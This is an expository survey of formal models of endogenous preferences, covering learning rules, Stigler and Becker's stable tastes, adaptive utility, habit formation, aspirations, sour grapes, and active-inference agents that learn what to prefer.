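# Endogenous preferences in formal models of agency: how imitation and experience change what an agent wants

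## Learning what works and changing what counts as success

Endogenous preferences change because of what happens to the people or other agents who hold them. Someone who moves abroad may come to like the local food, and may also start to care about things that only their new neighbours used to care about. Most economic models instead give each person fixed preferences and explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices, incomes or information. A model of endogenous preferences includes the process that changes an agent's preferences, which may depend on the agent's experience or on the agents it associates with. Economists, game theorists, cognitive scientists and philosophers have built such models, often with little reference to one another's work.

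In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Each action leads to an outcome, and the money, food or points that the action yields are its material payoff. Agents can value the same payoff differently. A millionaire and a student who each win fifty pounds, for example, may care about it very differently. A utility function represents how an agent values outcomes by giving each one a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that the agent ranks higher. The broader term "standard of evaluation" covers whatever an agent uses at a given time to rank outcomes, including ideals, rules of thumb and the opinions of friends. A utility function is the usual formal version of such a standard.

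### The ordinary learning rule

An agent that does not know what its actions will bring can find out by trying them. In the simplest models it keeps one number, Q, for each action. Q is its estimate of what the action is worth, and after each trial the agent corrects it:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The term in brackets is the error in the old estimate. With α = 1, the new estimate is simply the latest reward, and with α close to 0, the estimate hardly changes. If an action always brings the same reward, each trial multiplies the error by 1 − α, so Q approaches r from any starting point.

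Everything that moves in this rule is a belief. The reward comes from outside, like the score in a video game, and the agent only has to learn how to get more of it. To make preferences endogenous, a modeller replaces r by uₜ(outcome), the number that the agent's utility function gives to the outcome at time t, and adds another rule that updates the function:

uₜ₊₁ = F(uₜ, the agent's own outcomes, what other agents do or value)

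The standard of evaluation can change in response to the agent's own outcomes (the outcome channel) or to other agents' actions or values (the social channel). A model can use either channel or both. Other people can also change someone's behaviour without changing the standard. For example, a friend who mentions that a restaurant has a new cook passes on information, which belongs in Q.

### One agent, two switches

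An agent chooses every day between two canteen dishes. A plate of B is worth 6 to it, and it knows this. A plate of A would be worth 10, but the agent has never eaten A and expects only 4, so it orders B. One day B has run out and the agent eats A. With α = 0.5, its estimate rises to 4 + 0.5 × (10 − 4) = 7, and the next day it orders A by choice. The meal changed the agent's estimate of A but not its standard of evaluation, by which A was worth 10 all along.

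Now suppose the novelty wears off after one plate, so that A is worth 5 from then on. The recipe and portion stay the same, and only the valuation has dropped.

| Plate of A | What A is worth to the agent | Estimate before | Estimate after | Next order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 7 | A |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 6 | A (a tie with B, so the agent stays put) |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 5.5 | B |

The agent returns to B because its standard has changed, which was not why it moved to A. Its estimates lag behind the new standard, so for two meals it orders a dish that is already worse than B by that standard. Even a complete record of its choices would therefore date the change wrongly.

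An onlooker who sees only the orders can't tell whether the agent's palate changed. Suppose it never did, and the cook happened to produce one excellent plate of A, worth 10, followed by two ordinary ones worth 5 each. The estimates still run 7, 6, 5.5, as before, and the agent goes back to B on the same day. The move to A is ambiguous too, because the agent may have been right to expect a 4 and then acquired the taste by eating A.

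This difficulty is general because, in choice theory, preferences determine choice only together with expectations, so each observed choice depends on two unknowns (Rosenberg 2009, *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics*). Freese (2008), in *Preferences and the Explanation of Social Behavior*, describes a related circularity. Nobody can observe another person's wants directly, and social scientists often infer them from the behaviour those wants should explain. More data can help. If the onlooker tasted the plates and found them identical, that would rule out variable cooking as an explanation, though the agent might still have learned that A gives it indigestion. In the laboratory, experimenters try to separate the cases by controlling what participants know.

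A change in utility can even make up for a missing belief. *Coping with Complexity* (Cohen and Axelrod, 1984) describes a factory manager who divides labour hours between production and maintenance with an incomplete understanding of how the factory works. The manager gets better results because their utility function changes.

Some of the confusion comes from the word "preference". In *From Belief Change to Preference Change*, Lang and van der Torre (2008) compare a diner who no longer wants a plate of sushi after hearing that the fish is old, a walker who stays in when it starts to rain, and someone who tires of one brand of mustard and begins to like another. Only the mustard eater's tastes have changed. The walker still prefers walking in the sun to staying in, and staying in to walking in the rain. The diner has learned something about the fish, but still prefers eating fresh sushi to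 eating nothing, and eating nothing to eating old sushi.

Lang and van der Torre point out that whether the diner's ranking changed depends on how finely one describes the outcomes. The ranking stays the same if the description includes freshness, but it flips if the description is only "eating the sushi". The same applies to the canteen example. If the outcome is "a plate of A", its worth fell from 10 to 5, but if "a first plate of A" and "a later plate of A" are different outcomes, the agent's values never changed.

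### Stable tastes and accumulated experience

Stigler and Becker make the most ambitious use of that move in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977). They compare tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and look the same to everyone, and propose to explain lasting or widespread changes in behaviour without any change in tastes.

In Stigler and Becker's model, a household values "commodities" that it produces at home from goods, time and skill, rather than the goods it buys. For example, a concert ticket is a good used to produce the commodity of music appreciation. How much appreciation an hour of listening produces depends on the listener's musical skill, which Stigler and Becker treat as a form of capital that grows with past appreciation. A practised listener gets more out of each hour, so the cost of a unit of appreciation falls and the listener consumes more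 of it, as people do when a price falls. Alfred Marshall had observed much earlier that the more good music people hear, the stronger their taste for it becomes. In Stigler and Becker's model, people listen more because their skill has grown, while their tastes stay the same.

The model yields predictions that don't follow from simply saying that tastes change. Suppose skill doubles the appreciation a listener gets from an hour of music, so the same appreciation takes half the time. If the listener then seeks more than twice as much appreciation, listening hours rise. If the increase is smaller, hours fall even though appreciation rises. So listening hours should grow with exposure only where demand for appreciation responds strongly to the time it takes.

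Heroin has the opposite effect. Each use runs the stock down, so later doses produce less euphoria and a given amount of euphoria costs more. The user ends up with less euphoria, but if demand for it responds only weakly to price, the user takes more heroin to limit the loss. Addiction is then a result of unresponsive demand, rather than its cause as is usually assumed. A tax on heroin would mostly take money from addicts and barely reduce their use.

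Stigler and Becker explain custom similarly. They argue that older people keep to old ways after a lasting change in their surroundings because they have fewer years left in which to make up for the effort of learning new ones. This explanation doesn't require old and young people to have different values. In their model, an advertisement raises the amount of a commodity that consumers believe they get from a product.

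They explain the social channel through fashion. People want social distinction, which is scarce. When others take up a new style, they lower everyone else's standing, so a person who wants to keep up has to buy the style too. A whole town can therefore end up wearing the same coat even though no one has adopted anyone else's values.

Stigler and Becker concede that their thesis cannot be proved directly, and ask readers to judge it by how productive it is. Their best argument is that an economist who may change people's tastes at will can explain anything, whereas known laws constrain explanations based on prices and incomes. The argument is strong, but economists keep some of that freedom because they still have to specify which goods build up skill, how quickly and in whom, and general price theory does not supply the answers. Stigler and Becker more or less admit this when they say they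 would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart.

Freese finds the position much less radical than the slogan about mountains. In ordinary speech, a listener who moves from the "Blue Danube" to the "Well-Tempered Clavier" has changed preferences because of experience, and the stock of musical skill is in effect a simple model of learning or socialisation. The stock plays the role of the outcome channel introduced above, but inside a fixed utility function. How much a model holds fixed is a matter of degree. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* describes models that let only the agent's information change, models that also let its prior beliefs change, and models that let its fundamental desires change too.

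### Learning a taste one already has

Adaptive utility, a theory Cyert and DeGroot originated in 1975, keeps tastes stable in another way, by assuming that the agent has a settled taste but does not yet know what it is. *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility* (Cyert and DeGroot, 1987) treats trying things out as an investment whose return is information about one's own utility function.

*Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility* (Houlding, 2008) formalizes this. A parameter θ, the agent's "state of mind", stands for its true tastes, and each possible θ has an ordinary utility function u(outcome | θ). The agent assigns probabilities to the values of θ and ranks outcomes by the probability-weighted average of these functions. As evidence comes in, it updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, which changes the average but not the true θ.

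His example is a shopper who has eaten plenty of apples but never a banana. If an apple is worth 7, and the shopper thinks a banana is equally likely to be worth 10 or 2, the banana is worth 6 on average, so the apple is the better choice for a single lunch. Over two lunches, two apples are worth 14. Starting with a banana is worth 6 on average for the first lunch and 8.5 for the second, when the shopper can choose another banana if it was worth 10 or an apple at 7 if it wasn't. The total is 14.5, so the shopper should try the banana, even though it is worth less on average for the first lunch. If the banana turns out to be worth only 2, an onlooker will see the shopper buy a banana on Monday and an apple on Tuesday, even though the shopper's tastes haven't changed.

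People clearly do learn about themselves in this way; Houlding asks why anybody would test-drive a car otherwise. He also reviews a study by Erdem and Keane of laundry detergent purchases by 3,000 American households. They compared a model in which households try unfamiliar brands to learn about them with one in which households buy whatever looks best today, and the forward-looking model described the purchases slightly better. Both models hold tastes fixed, so the result is not evidence against a model in which using a detergent makes people fond of it. *Demand* (2011), a survey chapter on the arts, includes both kinds of explanation, citing accumulated consumption capital and "learning by consuming" as theories of how taste grows with exposure.

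Supporters of adaptive utility disagree about how much it explains. Cyert and DeGroot saw fads in style and products as evidence for the theory, with consumers revising their beliefs about what they like. Houlding accepts the theory as an account of how one should choose, but thinks fads more likely reflect a change in the utilities themselves. He also doubts that it explains why a house seller who receives an offer at exactly the asking price might then no longer want to sell at that price. Adaptive utility covers this case only if the offer's arrival alone teaches the seller something about her own tastes. He seems right on both counts, because the theory treats every change of mind as a discovery, and it is hard to identify what a person has discovered when their taste in hemlines changes.

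### Rewriting a changing utility as a fixed one

The argument between changing and stable tastes has a formal side, and formally the friends of stability can always win. Let h be the agent's history, meaning all its own outcomes so far and everything it has seen others do. Given a starting function u₀ and the updating rule F, the history determines the current utility function: apply F once for each step. Now define

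V(x, h) = uₜ(x), where uₜ is the function that history h produces.

V is a single, unchanging function of outcomes and histories. In the canteen, V gives B a 6 after every history, and gives A a 10 if the agent has never eaten it and a 5 if it has. If tastes also drift with age or by chance, the modeller can include the date or the chance event in h. Day (1986), in *A Note on Endogenous Preferences and Adaptive Economizing*, describes a philosophical version of this idea, which he traces to Descartes and Kant. In that version, how experience shapes behaviour depends on an innate "deep structure", so a theory of that structure would in principle be enough. In the model here, the deep structure consists of u₀ and F.

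The rewriting always succeeds, so its success is no evidence that tastes are stable. Stronger claims can fail, such as the claim that a fixed function over outcomes alone, not histories, fits the agent's choices. *Freedom Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* concerns this kind of function, which exists if a sequence of improvements never leads back to its starting point. An improvement is a step that the agent prefers at the time it takes it. The canteen agent fails this condition because going from B to A is an improvement while A is worth 10, and going back to B is an improvement once A is worth 5, so no single ranking of the two dishes is consistent with both steps.

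V ranks the available outcomes correctly at any given history, but it does not by itself rank one history against another, which is what matters most for judging a life or a policy. Suppose we multiply every number that applies after the first plate of A by ten, so that A is worth 50 and B is worth 60. The agent still makes the same choice between the dishes at every point. But a newcomer's first plate of A, at 10, used to score higher than a veteran's plate of B, at 6, and now scores far lower, because B is at 60. Choices made within each history therefore don't show which scaling is right. Someone has to specify whether the agent ranks histories by the standard it begins with, the one it ends up with or some other. An agent that foresees its own change faces this question before it acts.

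Stigler and Becker answer the question by assuming that a person adds up utility over a lifetime, with a unit of music appreciation entering the same utility function at every age. They conclude that a heroin user who accurately foresaw the harm is better off than if someone had prevented the use. This conclusion depends on the lifetime sum being the right measure of how well off someone is.

Adaptive utility also faces this problem, because the agent averages over states of mind and so needs utilities that are comparable between them. Houlding therefore requires the agent to be able to compare gambles such as a middling outcome under one set of tastes and a chance of a better outcome under another. Without such comparisons, rescaling the utilities in one state of mind can change which option has the highest average utility.

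### Inferring the preferences of an agent that is still learning

Computer scientists face the same difficulty when they design algorithms to infer preferences from behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward an agent is pursuing from its actions, and the standard methods assume that the agent already acts more or less optimally. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. Its motivating example is a film recommender whose user tries a range of genres before settling on thrillers. A predictor observes the learner's actions but not its rewards, and tries to recover the reward function R. R stays fixed while the learner's estimate of it changes over time.

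Even so, the predictor may recover very little of the learner's rewards. If a learner's average shortfall per step, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks towards zero, the predictor can do nearly as well as the learner by naming the learner's previous action as the best one. But it cannot in general find out how the learner ranks the other actions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this with a learner that takes the same action every time. Its behaviour fits a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for all others, but fits equal rewards for every action just as well. The predictor cannot tell these two possibilities apart however long it watches, so its accumulated error can grow in proportion to the time spent.

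A predictor can find out more about rewards from a noisier learner. Suppose the learner takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × estimated reward), where a larger β means less noise. It then takes second-best actions more often than third-best ones, and the predictor can infer differences in reward from these frequencies. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a bound on the predictor's error that holds if the learner's estimates approach R fast enough.

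That condition excludes an agent whose standard of evaluation keeps changing. Suppose the method is applied anyway, with β = 1, to an agent that chooses A over B three times out of four for a thousand rounds, then one time in four for the next thousand. The earlier choices imply that the reward for A is about 1.1 (the logarithm of 3) higher than the reward for B, and the later ones imply the reverse. Each action accounts for half of all the choices, so the method would estimate equal rewards and treat the agent as indifferent. If the agent's taste flipped halfway, it was never indifferent. Looking only at recent rounds would reveal the change in behaviour but not the reason for it, because an agent that had always liked B better, but needed a thousand rounds to find out, could make exactly the same choices.

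## Models in which desires follow experience

An observer who sees only an agent's choices cannot tell whether its preferences have changed or it has learned something new. A modeller can avoid this problem by specifying in the model how preferences change. Several families of models do this through the outcome channel, so that what an agent has obtained, or failed to obtain, changes what it wants next.

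Experience can change the level of outcome that satisfies an agent, or it can change how the agent ranks outcomes. A runner who was once pleased to finish ten kilometres in 50 minutes may now be pleased only with 45. She still prefers faster times to slower ones, so her ranking is the same, but the new level can affect what she does. For example, she may go back to training after a 48-minute race that would once have pleased her. If she comes to like swimming more than running, her ranking has changed.

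### Habit formation

Pollak (1970), in *Habit Formation and Dynamic Demand Functions*, models consumers whose past consumption sets a level that their present consumption has to exceed. For someone who buys coffee (x) and fruit (y) every week, a simple version is

uₜ = ½ log(xₜ − bₜ) + ½ log(yₜ), with bₜ = βxₜ₋₁

Here b is the habit level, and only coffee above it adds to her utility. The number β, between 0 and 1, is the share of last week's coffee that carries over into this week's habit. A fuller version adds a fixed amount to b for the coffee she would need even without a habit.

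Suppose β is ½, she has 10 pounds a week, and a unit of either good costs a pound. With no habit yet, she splits her money evenly and buys 5 coffees. The next week her habit level is 2.5. She spends 2.50 to reach it and splits the remaining 7.50 evenly, which brings her to 6.25 coffees. The week after that she buys 6.56, and her purchases eventually level off at 6.67. Her coffee consumption has risen by a third while prices, income and information stayed the same.

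The model also predicts that if coffee then doubles in price, she cuts back to 4.17 in the first week, because her habit was formed when she drank 6.67. As the habit weakens, her purchases keep falling until they settle at 3.33. An economist who measured her response after only a week would therefore underestimate the full effect of the price rise.

A coffee habit can change how she ranks combinations of goods, but not how she ranks amounts of coffee alone. She prefers more coffee to less at every habit level, although six cups satisfy her less than they used to. Without a habit, she prefers 4 coffees and 7 pieces of fruit to 6 coffees and 4 pieces of fruit, because the equal weights mean that she ranks combinations by the product of the two amounts (28 against 24). With a habit level of 3, only the coffees beyond the first 3 count, so the products become 1 × 7 = 7 and 3 × 4 = 12, and her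 preference reverses.

In this version, the consumer takes her habit as given each week and ignores how today's coffee will affect how much she drinks next week. A consumer who foresaw this effect might drink less from the start, but to decide how much less, she would have to compare weeks that she will judge by different standards.

In *Habit formation and long-run utility functions*, Pollak asks whether a single fixed utility function can account for demand once habits have settled. One can in the coffee example, where the settled consumer spends two thirds of her income on coffee at any price, as would someone with the fixed utility function ⅔ log(x) + ⅓ log(y). But Pollak gives a counterexample to von Weizsäcker's conjecture about the existence of such functions, and shows that with linear habits they exist only if short-run demand meets a particular condition.

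Even where a long-run function exists, it need not describe anybody's preferences. The function in the example predicts what the consumer will eventually buy, but she never ranks bundles by it. It ranks 4 coffees and 9 pieces of fruit above 6 coffees and 3.5 pieces of fruit, whereas the settled consumer, with her habit level of 3.33, prefers the second bundle.

### Reference points

The moving level can also be an expected payoff. Beggs (2021), in *Reference Points and Learning*, studies agents that judge each outcome as a gain or a loss relative to what they have come to expect, and then adjust the expectation:

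V ← V + αΦ(outcome − V)

This is the ordinary learning rule plus a function Φ that can weight losses differently from gains. Suppose a lottery pays 10 or nothing with equal probability, and an agent weights losses twice as heavily as gains. Its reference point V settles around 3.33, where weighted gains and losses cancel out (10 − V = 2V). An agent that weighted both equally would settle around 5. The first agent would accept a sure 4 instead of the lottery, and the second would refuse it.

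Beggs proves a general version of this for agents that move between different situations in a stable environment. Under mild conditions, the agents come to value a situation as its present payoff plus the sure amount they would treat as equivalent to the uncertain future. Economists call such preferences recursive, and had usually justified them by axioms rather than a learning process. Beggs also cites Niv and colleagues, who found that a model that weights losses more heavily fitted brain-scan data better than the standard learning rule.

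In this model the reference point moves and Φ stays fixed. The agent ends up with a stable ranking of lotteries, but the ranking follows from how it weighted gains and losses from the beginning. The agent gets its information about the lotteries from experience, so the process is closer to learning than to a change of taste. Beggs assumes that agents use reference points and does not explain why.

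### Aspirations that rise and fall

An agent with an aspiration level sorts payoffs into successes and failures. It need not look for the best action, and keeps doing what it did before as long as the result is good enough. Economists call this satisficing. The aspiration can follow experience by a simple rule:

Aₜ₊₁ = λAₜ + (1 − λ) × latest payoff

When λ is close to 1, aspirations change slowly. The rule changes only the aspiration level, so the agent never comes to prefer a smaller payoff to a larger one.

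In *Evolving aspirations and cooperation*, Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998) study two such players in repeated games with two actions each. These games include the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A player switches action only after a payoff below its aspiration, with a probability that depends on the shortfall. Occasionally a random "tremble" also changes an aspiration. Karandikar and colleagues prove that if aspirations move slowly enough and trembles are rare enough, both players end up cooperating most of the time.

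Changing aspirations can lead two defectors to cooperate. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets nothing. Ann and Bob both defect and both aspire to 1, so they are satisfied and keep defecting. Then a small random shock raises Ann's aspiration to 1.2. A payoff of 1 now disappoints her, and after a while she tries cooperating. She gets nothing and Bob gets 4, which raises his aspiration slightly above 1. Ann goes back to defecting, but mutual defection now disappoints both of them. If they both switch to cooperating in the same round, each gets 3, both are satisfied, and their aspirations start to rise towards 3.

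A tremble can upset mutual cooperation too. Suppose it makes Ann want more than 3, and she defects. Bob gets nothing, so he soon defects as well, and both then get 1. But their aspirations are still close to 3, so every combination of actions except mutual cooperation leaves at least one of them dissatisfied, and they keep switching until they both cooperate again. This return to cooperation requires aspirations to adjust slowly. If they fell quickly, a few rounds of mutual defection would lower both players' aspirations to 1, and they would be satisfied with defecting.

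Ann and Bob change only in what each will tolerate. Neither comes to care about the other or to value cooperation for its own sake, though someone watching them might think they had become kinder.

Moving aspirations can help even an agent on its own, but they are not always an advantage. *Naive Reinforcement Learning with Endogenous Aspirations* (Börgers and Sarin, 2000) studies an agent that becomes more likely to repeat an action after a payoff above its aspiration level and less likely after a payoff below it. Börgers and Sarin find that adjusting the aspiration can improve long-run results, because it stops the agent from being dissatisfied with even the best action available. Suppose action A always pays 0.4 and action B always pays 0.6. With a fixed aspiration of 0.8, both count as failures, so each try of B makes the agent less likely to choose B again, and it keeps going back to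 A. If the aspiration can move, it falls towards the payoffs the agent gets. Once it lies between 0.4 and 0.6, B counts as a success and A as a failure, and the agent comes to choose B.

Börgers and Sarin find that when payoffs are uncertain, moving aspirations can lead to "probability matching", in which the decision-maker chooses each action roughly in proportion to how often it succeeds. Suppose A pays 1 seven times in ten, B pays 1 three times in ten, and both otherwise pay nothing. Always choosing A is best and earns 0.7 on average. But an agent whose aspiration has settled at its average payoff is disappointed whenever A fails, and becomes more likely to choose B. If its choice probabilities shift in proportion to the gap between payoff and aspiration, the shifts towards A and B balance when it chooses A about 68 per cent of the time, which earns about 0.57 on average.

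### Sour grapes

An agent with low aspirations would still take more if someone offered it. In La Fontaine's fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides they are not worth having, and presumably would not take them even as a gift. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster uses the fable as his model of adaptive preference formation, in which people stop wanting what they cannot have.

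Elster distinguishes adaptive preference formation, which happens without the person noticing or intending it, from character planning, in which people deliberately shape their desires to suit their circumstances. A violinist who will never be a soloist might come to find solo careers vulgar without knowing why, which would be adaptive preference formation. If she instead accepted that she will not have a solo career and set out to develop a love of chamber music, that would be character planning. Elster observes that adaptive preference formation typically downgrades options a person cannot have, while character planning typically aims to upgrade the options that are available.

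Both processes change the ranking of outcomes. The fable is a less clear case, because a fox that thinks the grapes are sour has changed its belief about them and may like sweet grapes as much as ever. Lang and van der Torre's diner, who turned down the old sushi, is in the same position. The fox's desire would change only if it lost interest in grapes it knew to be sweet.

*Illustration 1: desire weights.* An agent gives one outcome a weight of 0.8 and another a weight of 0.2. Each time it receives an outcome, the weights move a fifth of the way towards that outcome. Suppose it only receives the second outcome.

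| Times it has received the second outcome | Weight of the first | Weight of the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.59 |

The ranking reverses at the third step. If the first outcome becomes available after two steps, the agent still chooses it, and each choice strengthens the original desire. If it becomes available after three, the agent rejects it, and its weights shift even further towards the outcome it previously had to take. Forcing the agent to take the first outcome once at that point would change the weights to 0.53 and 0.47 and restore the original ranking, but an agent that is free to choose may never have that experience.

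The rule cannot represent Elster's distinction. Because the weights add up to 1, upgrading one outcome is the same as downgrading the other. The rule also works the same way whether or not the agent notices the change. A model of the violinist who plans her character would need an added standard by which she compares the desires she might adopt. We also cannot tell from the final weights whether the agent is well off with the outcome it has learned to want.

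Ramirez Barrios and Diaz Ochoa, in *Fairness State with Plastic Preferences*, simulate a crude form of preference change after disappointment. A hundred individuals, each with a ranking of a hundred kinds of goods, enter a store in random order and fill their baskets. They then look into each other's baskets and feel envy when someone else has more of a good that they rank highly. With fixed rankings, total envy grows in proportion to the number of comparisons. In a second version, people who see a neighbour with a good they wanted and could not get draw a new ranking at random, and envy grows more slowly.

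Unlike Aesop's fox, these individuals do not adjust their desires to what they can get, since a random new list may well put the missing good back at the top. Ramirez Barrios and Diaz Ochoa call the randomness a strong restriction of their model. Still, envy can fall in the simulation even when desires do not move towards what is available, so a fall in envy alone does not show that desires have adapted.

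### Preferences as expectations

In the models so far, the agent starts with a preference and experience changes it. Active inference, a theory of behaviour from neuroscience, allows an agent to start without one. It represents preferences as a probability distribution over outcomes, and the outcomes an agent prefers are the ones it expects its plans to bring about. The utility of an outcome is the logarithm of its probability, plus a constant.

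An active inference agent chooses plans with low "expected free energy". This quantity is lower when the predicted outcomes are closer to the ones the agent prefers, and when the agent would learn more about its surroundings, so the agent has a built-in reason to explore. It tries to make outcomes occur in proportion to their preferred probabilities, whereas an agent that maximises reward tries to spend all its time in the best state.

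Modellers usually choose the probabilities that represent an active inference agent's preferences. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) note that these agents cannot in general learn what they should want, but point to a few exceptions. In those, the agent keeps a count for each outcome and adds one whenever it occurs. Its preference for an outcome is that outcome's share of the total count.

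In a model with preference counts, an agent that starts with counts of (1, 1) for two outcomes prefers neither. After it encounters the first outcome eight times and the second not at all, its counts are (9, 1) and its preferences are 0.9 and 0.1.

Each new encounter matters less than the one before, because the total keeps growing. If the agent now meets the second outcome once, its preference for the first falls only from 0.9 to 0.82, and it takes nine encounters in a row to reverse the ranking. With the desire weights of the previous illustration, which always move by a fifth, an agent at 0.9 and 0.1 would need only three. Counts therefore make early experience hard to undo. A statistician might use the same arithmetic to estimate how often the two outcomes occur, and the numbers become preferences only because the agent uses them as a target.

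In *Active inference*, Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) tried this in a version of Frozen Lake, a standard test environment for learning algorithms. The lake is a three-by-three grid with a Frisbee on one square and a hole in another. An agent that reaches either stays there. When the experimenters set the preferences by hand, they gave the Frisbee a utility 8 units higher than the hole, so the agent expected the Frisbee about 3,000 times as often. With the Frisbee in a fixed place, this agent averaged 99.9 out of 100. An agent with no preferences and no way to learn any ended up at the Frisbee half the time and in the hole the other half.

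Next, Sajid and colleagues let agents learn their preferences from equal starting counts, without any reward signal. What the agents learned to prefer depended on what happened to them early on. In some trials the agent came across the hole first, kept falling into it, and learned to prefer it. In others it kept finding the Frisbee and learned to prefer that.

In a further set of trials, the agent learned about the lake and its own preferences at the same time. At first every square was attractive because it was new. As the counts built up, the agent's preference for the familiar outcome came to outweigh its curiosity, and after five trials it went straight to the hole. This is a clear change in ranking, since the agent began by ranking all outcomes equally.

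The learned preferences were much weaker than the ones set by hand. Counts of (9, 1) give a utility difference of only about 2.2 (the natural logarithm of 9), and a difference of 8 would take nearly 3,000 encounters. A modest preference was apparently enough on a small lake where nothing competed with it.

### Constant and volatile surroundings

Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, study what happens to an agent's preferences when its surroundings keep changing. Their agent, Pepper (from "preference learning"), never receives a reward signal. It first learns a model of its environment, and the model then stays fixed. After each episode of 50 steps, the agent updates its counts of what it has experienced and uses the resulting preferences in the next episode. In the main version it counts its own internal states,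 which are compressed summaries of its situation, and in another version it counts types of tile.

Ten agents each went through 50 episodes on a larger Frozen Lake. The map stayed constant or changed every 40, 20 or 10 steps, or at every step. Sajid and colleagues measured exploration by comparing an agent's paths from different episodes. They used the greatest distance from any point on one path to the nearest point on another, so an agent that repeats the same route scores low.

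On the constant map, agents that counted internal states developed strong preferences and kept to a small patch of the lake. Exploration was greatest when the map changed every 20 steps, because the agents kept meeting unfamiliar states and their counts stayed spread out. When the map changed at every step, exploration fell. These agents developed two favourite locations and went straight to whichever was closer, ignoring the changes, which they could not predict.

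Agents on the constant map always started from the same place, while those on the changing maps started somewhere new in each episode, so their paths would differ even if their preferences were identical. This weakens the comparison with the constant map but does not affect the rise and fall among the changing maps. An agent that could not learn preferences also explored more as the map became less stable, so some of the exploration comes from curiosity alone.

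In further trials, Sajid and colleagues erased the agents' old preferences every five episodes. The agents then lost some preferences and acquired others, even on the constant map. Exploration rose slightly with the map's rate of change and no longer dropped on the most volatile map. The earlier return to fixed routes on that map therefore seems to depend on the agent never losing its counts.

### Learning what is acceptable in context

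Pepper adds up everything it meets in one set of counts. Srivastava and Schrater (2015), in *Learning What to Want*, propose a model in which an agent keeps separate records for different contexts, and records whether an option was acceptable there. It does not store how good the option was. Faced with a new set of options, the agent recalls contexts with similar sets and averages the records:

R(x) = Σ w(c) × p(x was acceptable in c) / Σ w(c)

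The weight w(c) is larger if the present options bring context c to mind and if x was often available in that context. R(x) is the learned desirability of x, and the agent picks the option with the highest value.

Srivastava and Schrater illustrate this with a thought experiment by Luce. A diner who sees salmon and steak on a menu chooses salmon. When he hears that the restaurant also serves frog legs, he switches to steak. In their version, he has found salmon acceptable 70 per cent of the time and steak 30 per cent of the time at restaurants with short menus, and the reverse at restaurants that serve frog legs. If the longer menu leads him to weight his short-menu experiences by 0.4 and the others by 0.6, salmon scores 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.46 and steak scores 0.54.

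The diner now ranks the two dishes differently, but arguably his tastes have not changed. He still has the same preferences between the dishes in each kind of restaurant and has only changed his mind about which kind he is in, much like the walker who stays in when it rains. In this model, tastes change when new experiences alter the records themselves.

Srivastava and Schrater expect people to go back to their first choice whenever the original menu returns, so experimenters can produce the same reversal repeatedly. They cite laboratory and market studies in which this happened. Under a rival theory, longer menus gradually reveal people's fixed tastes to them, so a preference that has reversed once should stay reversed.

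They also show that an agent of this kind will look as if it had a fixed utility function if three conditions hold. First, the agent ranks any two options the same way in every context where both appear. Second, its rankings are consistent across contexts, so that if it prefers x to y in one and y to z in another, it prefers x to z everywhere. Third, for any two options, it has met each without the other in the same number of contexts.

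The exposure condition is the unusual one. It holds in textbook models where every option is always available, and in many experiments where participants see all the options equally often. It probably fails for a household that could never afford luxuries. Economists may therefore find stable preferences in the laboratory partly because of how they design their experiments.

Srivastava and Schrater use the same idea to account for moving reference points. In an experiment by Vlaev and colleagues, participants paid much more to avoid a medium electric shock when the alternative was a mild one than when it was a strong one. Srivastava and Schrater's model attributes this difference to the other shock on offer, without needing a fixed value for each level of pain.

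Srivastava and Schrater's model also requires a lot of memory. Someone choosing a route to work for the 2,000th time would have to draw on all 1,999 earlier trips, and should find the choice harder than a new one, which is not what happens. Srivastava and Schrater acknowledge this and suggest that people recall only a small part of their experience. They also acknowledge that the model assumes people judge probabilities accurately, although people often don't.

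### Liking what is frequent

A critic might say that agents like these merely come to like whatever happens to them often, and that this does not amount to acquiring values. The simulations offer some support for this objection. Pepper agents that counted types of tile tended to prefer neutral tiles, which covered most of the map. In a second environment, a small three-dimensional room with red and green floor tiles and grey walls, Pepper agents developed a strong preference for looking at the walls, and those that started next to a wall were content to stay there.

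In *Active inference*, Sajid and colleagues reply that the critic is using the wrong measure of success. An active inference agent succeeds if it develops a consistent way of behaving and keeps it up over time, and a hole-seeking agent does this as well as a Frisbee-seeking one. They add that an agent learns to prefer outcomes it has shown it can achieve, and that these outcomes support its survival in its environment. They agree that such preferences are a defect if a designer wants the agent to do a particular job. The Pepper study likewise advises against using the method where people need to control an agent's behaviour, as with autonomous vehicles.

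The reply's argument about consistency is coherent, but it holds only by definition, because if success means consistency, no stable preference can be a mistake. Its argument about survival would be more persuasive if the simulations included death. Animals that often fall into dangerous holes tend to die, so what is familiar to the survivors is likely to be fairly safe. On the Frozen Lake, agents that fall into a hole stay in the simulation, and the hole becomes familiar because they cannot get out.

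An agent partly controls how often it has an experience, contrary to what the critic assumes. Once the agent has a slight preference, it acts on that preference and so brings about more of the encounters that strengthen it. Whether an experience counts as frequent also depends on how the modeller divides up experience. Pepper agents that counted four types of tile developed strong preferences on every map, while those that counted a much larger number of internal states did so only on some maps.

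Srivastava and Schrater's model seems better placed to answer the objection, because it uses the rate of acceptance. A dish that someone has had a thousand times and found acceptable 300 times scores 0.3, and one that was acceptable seven times out of ten scores 0.7. But the model treats any choice as a sign of acceptance, even if the person took the option only because it was closest. Someone who always has to take what is there will therefore record it as acceptable every time, so the model again bases desire on frequency for the people whose options are most limited.

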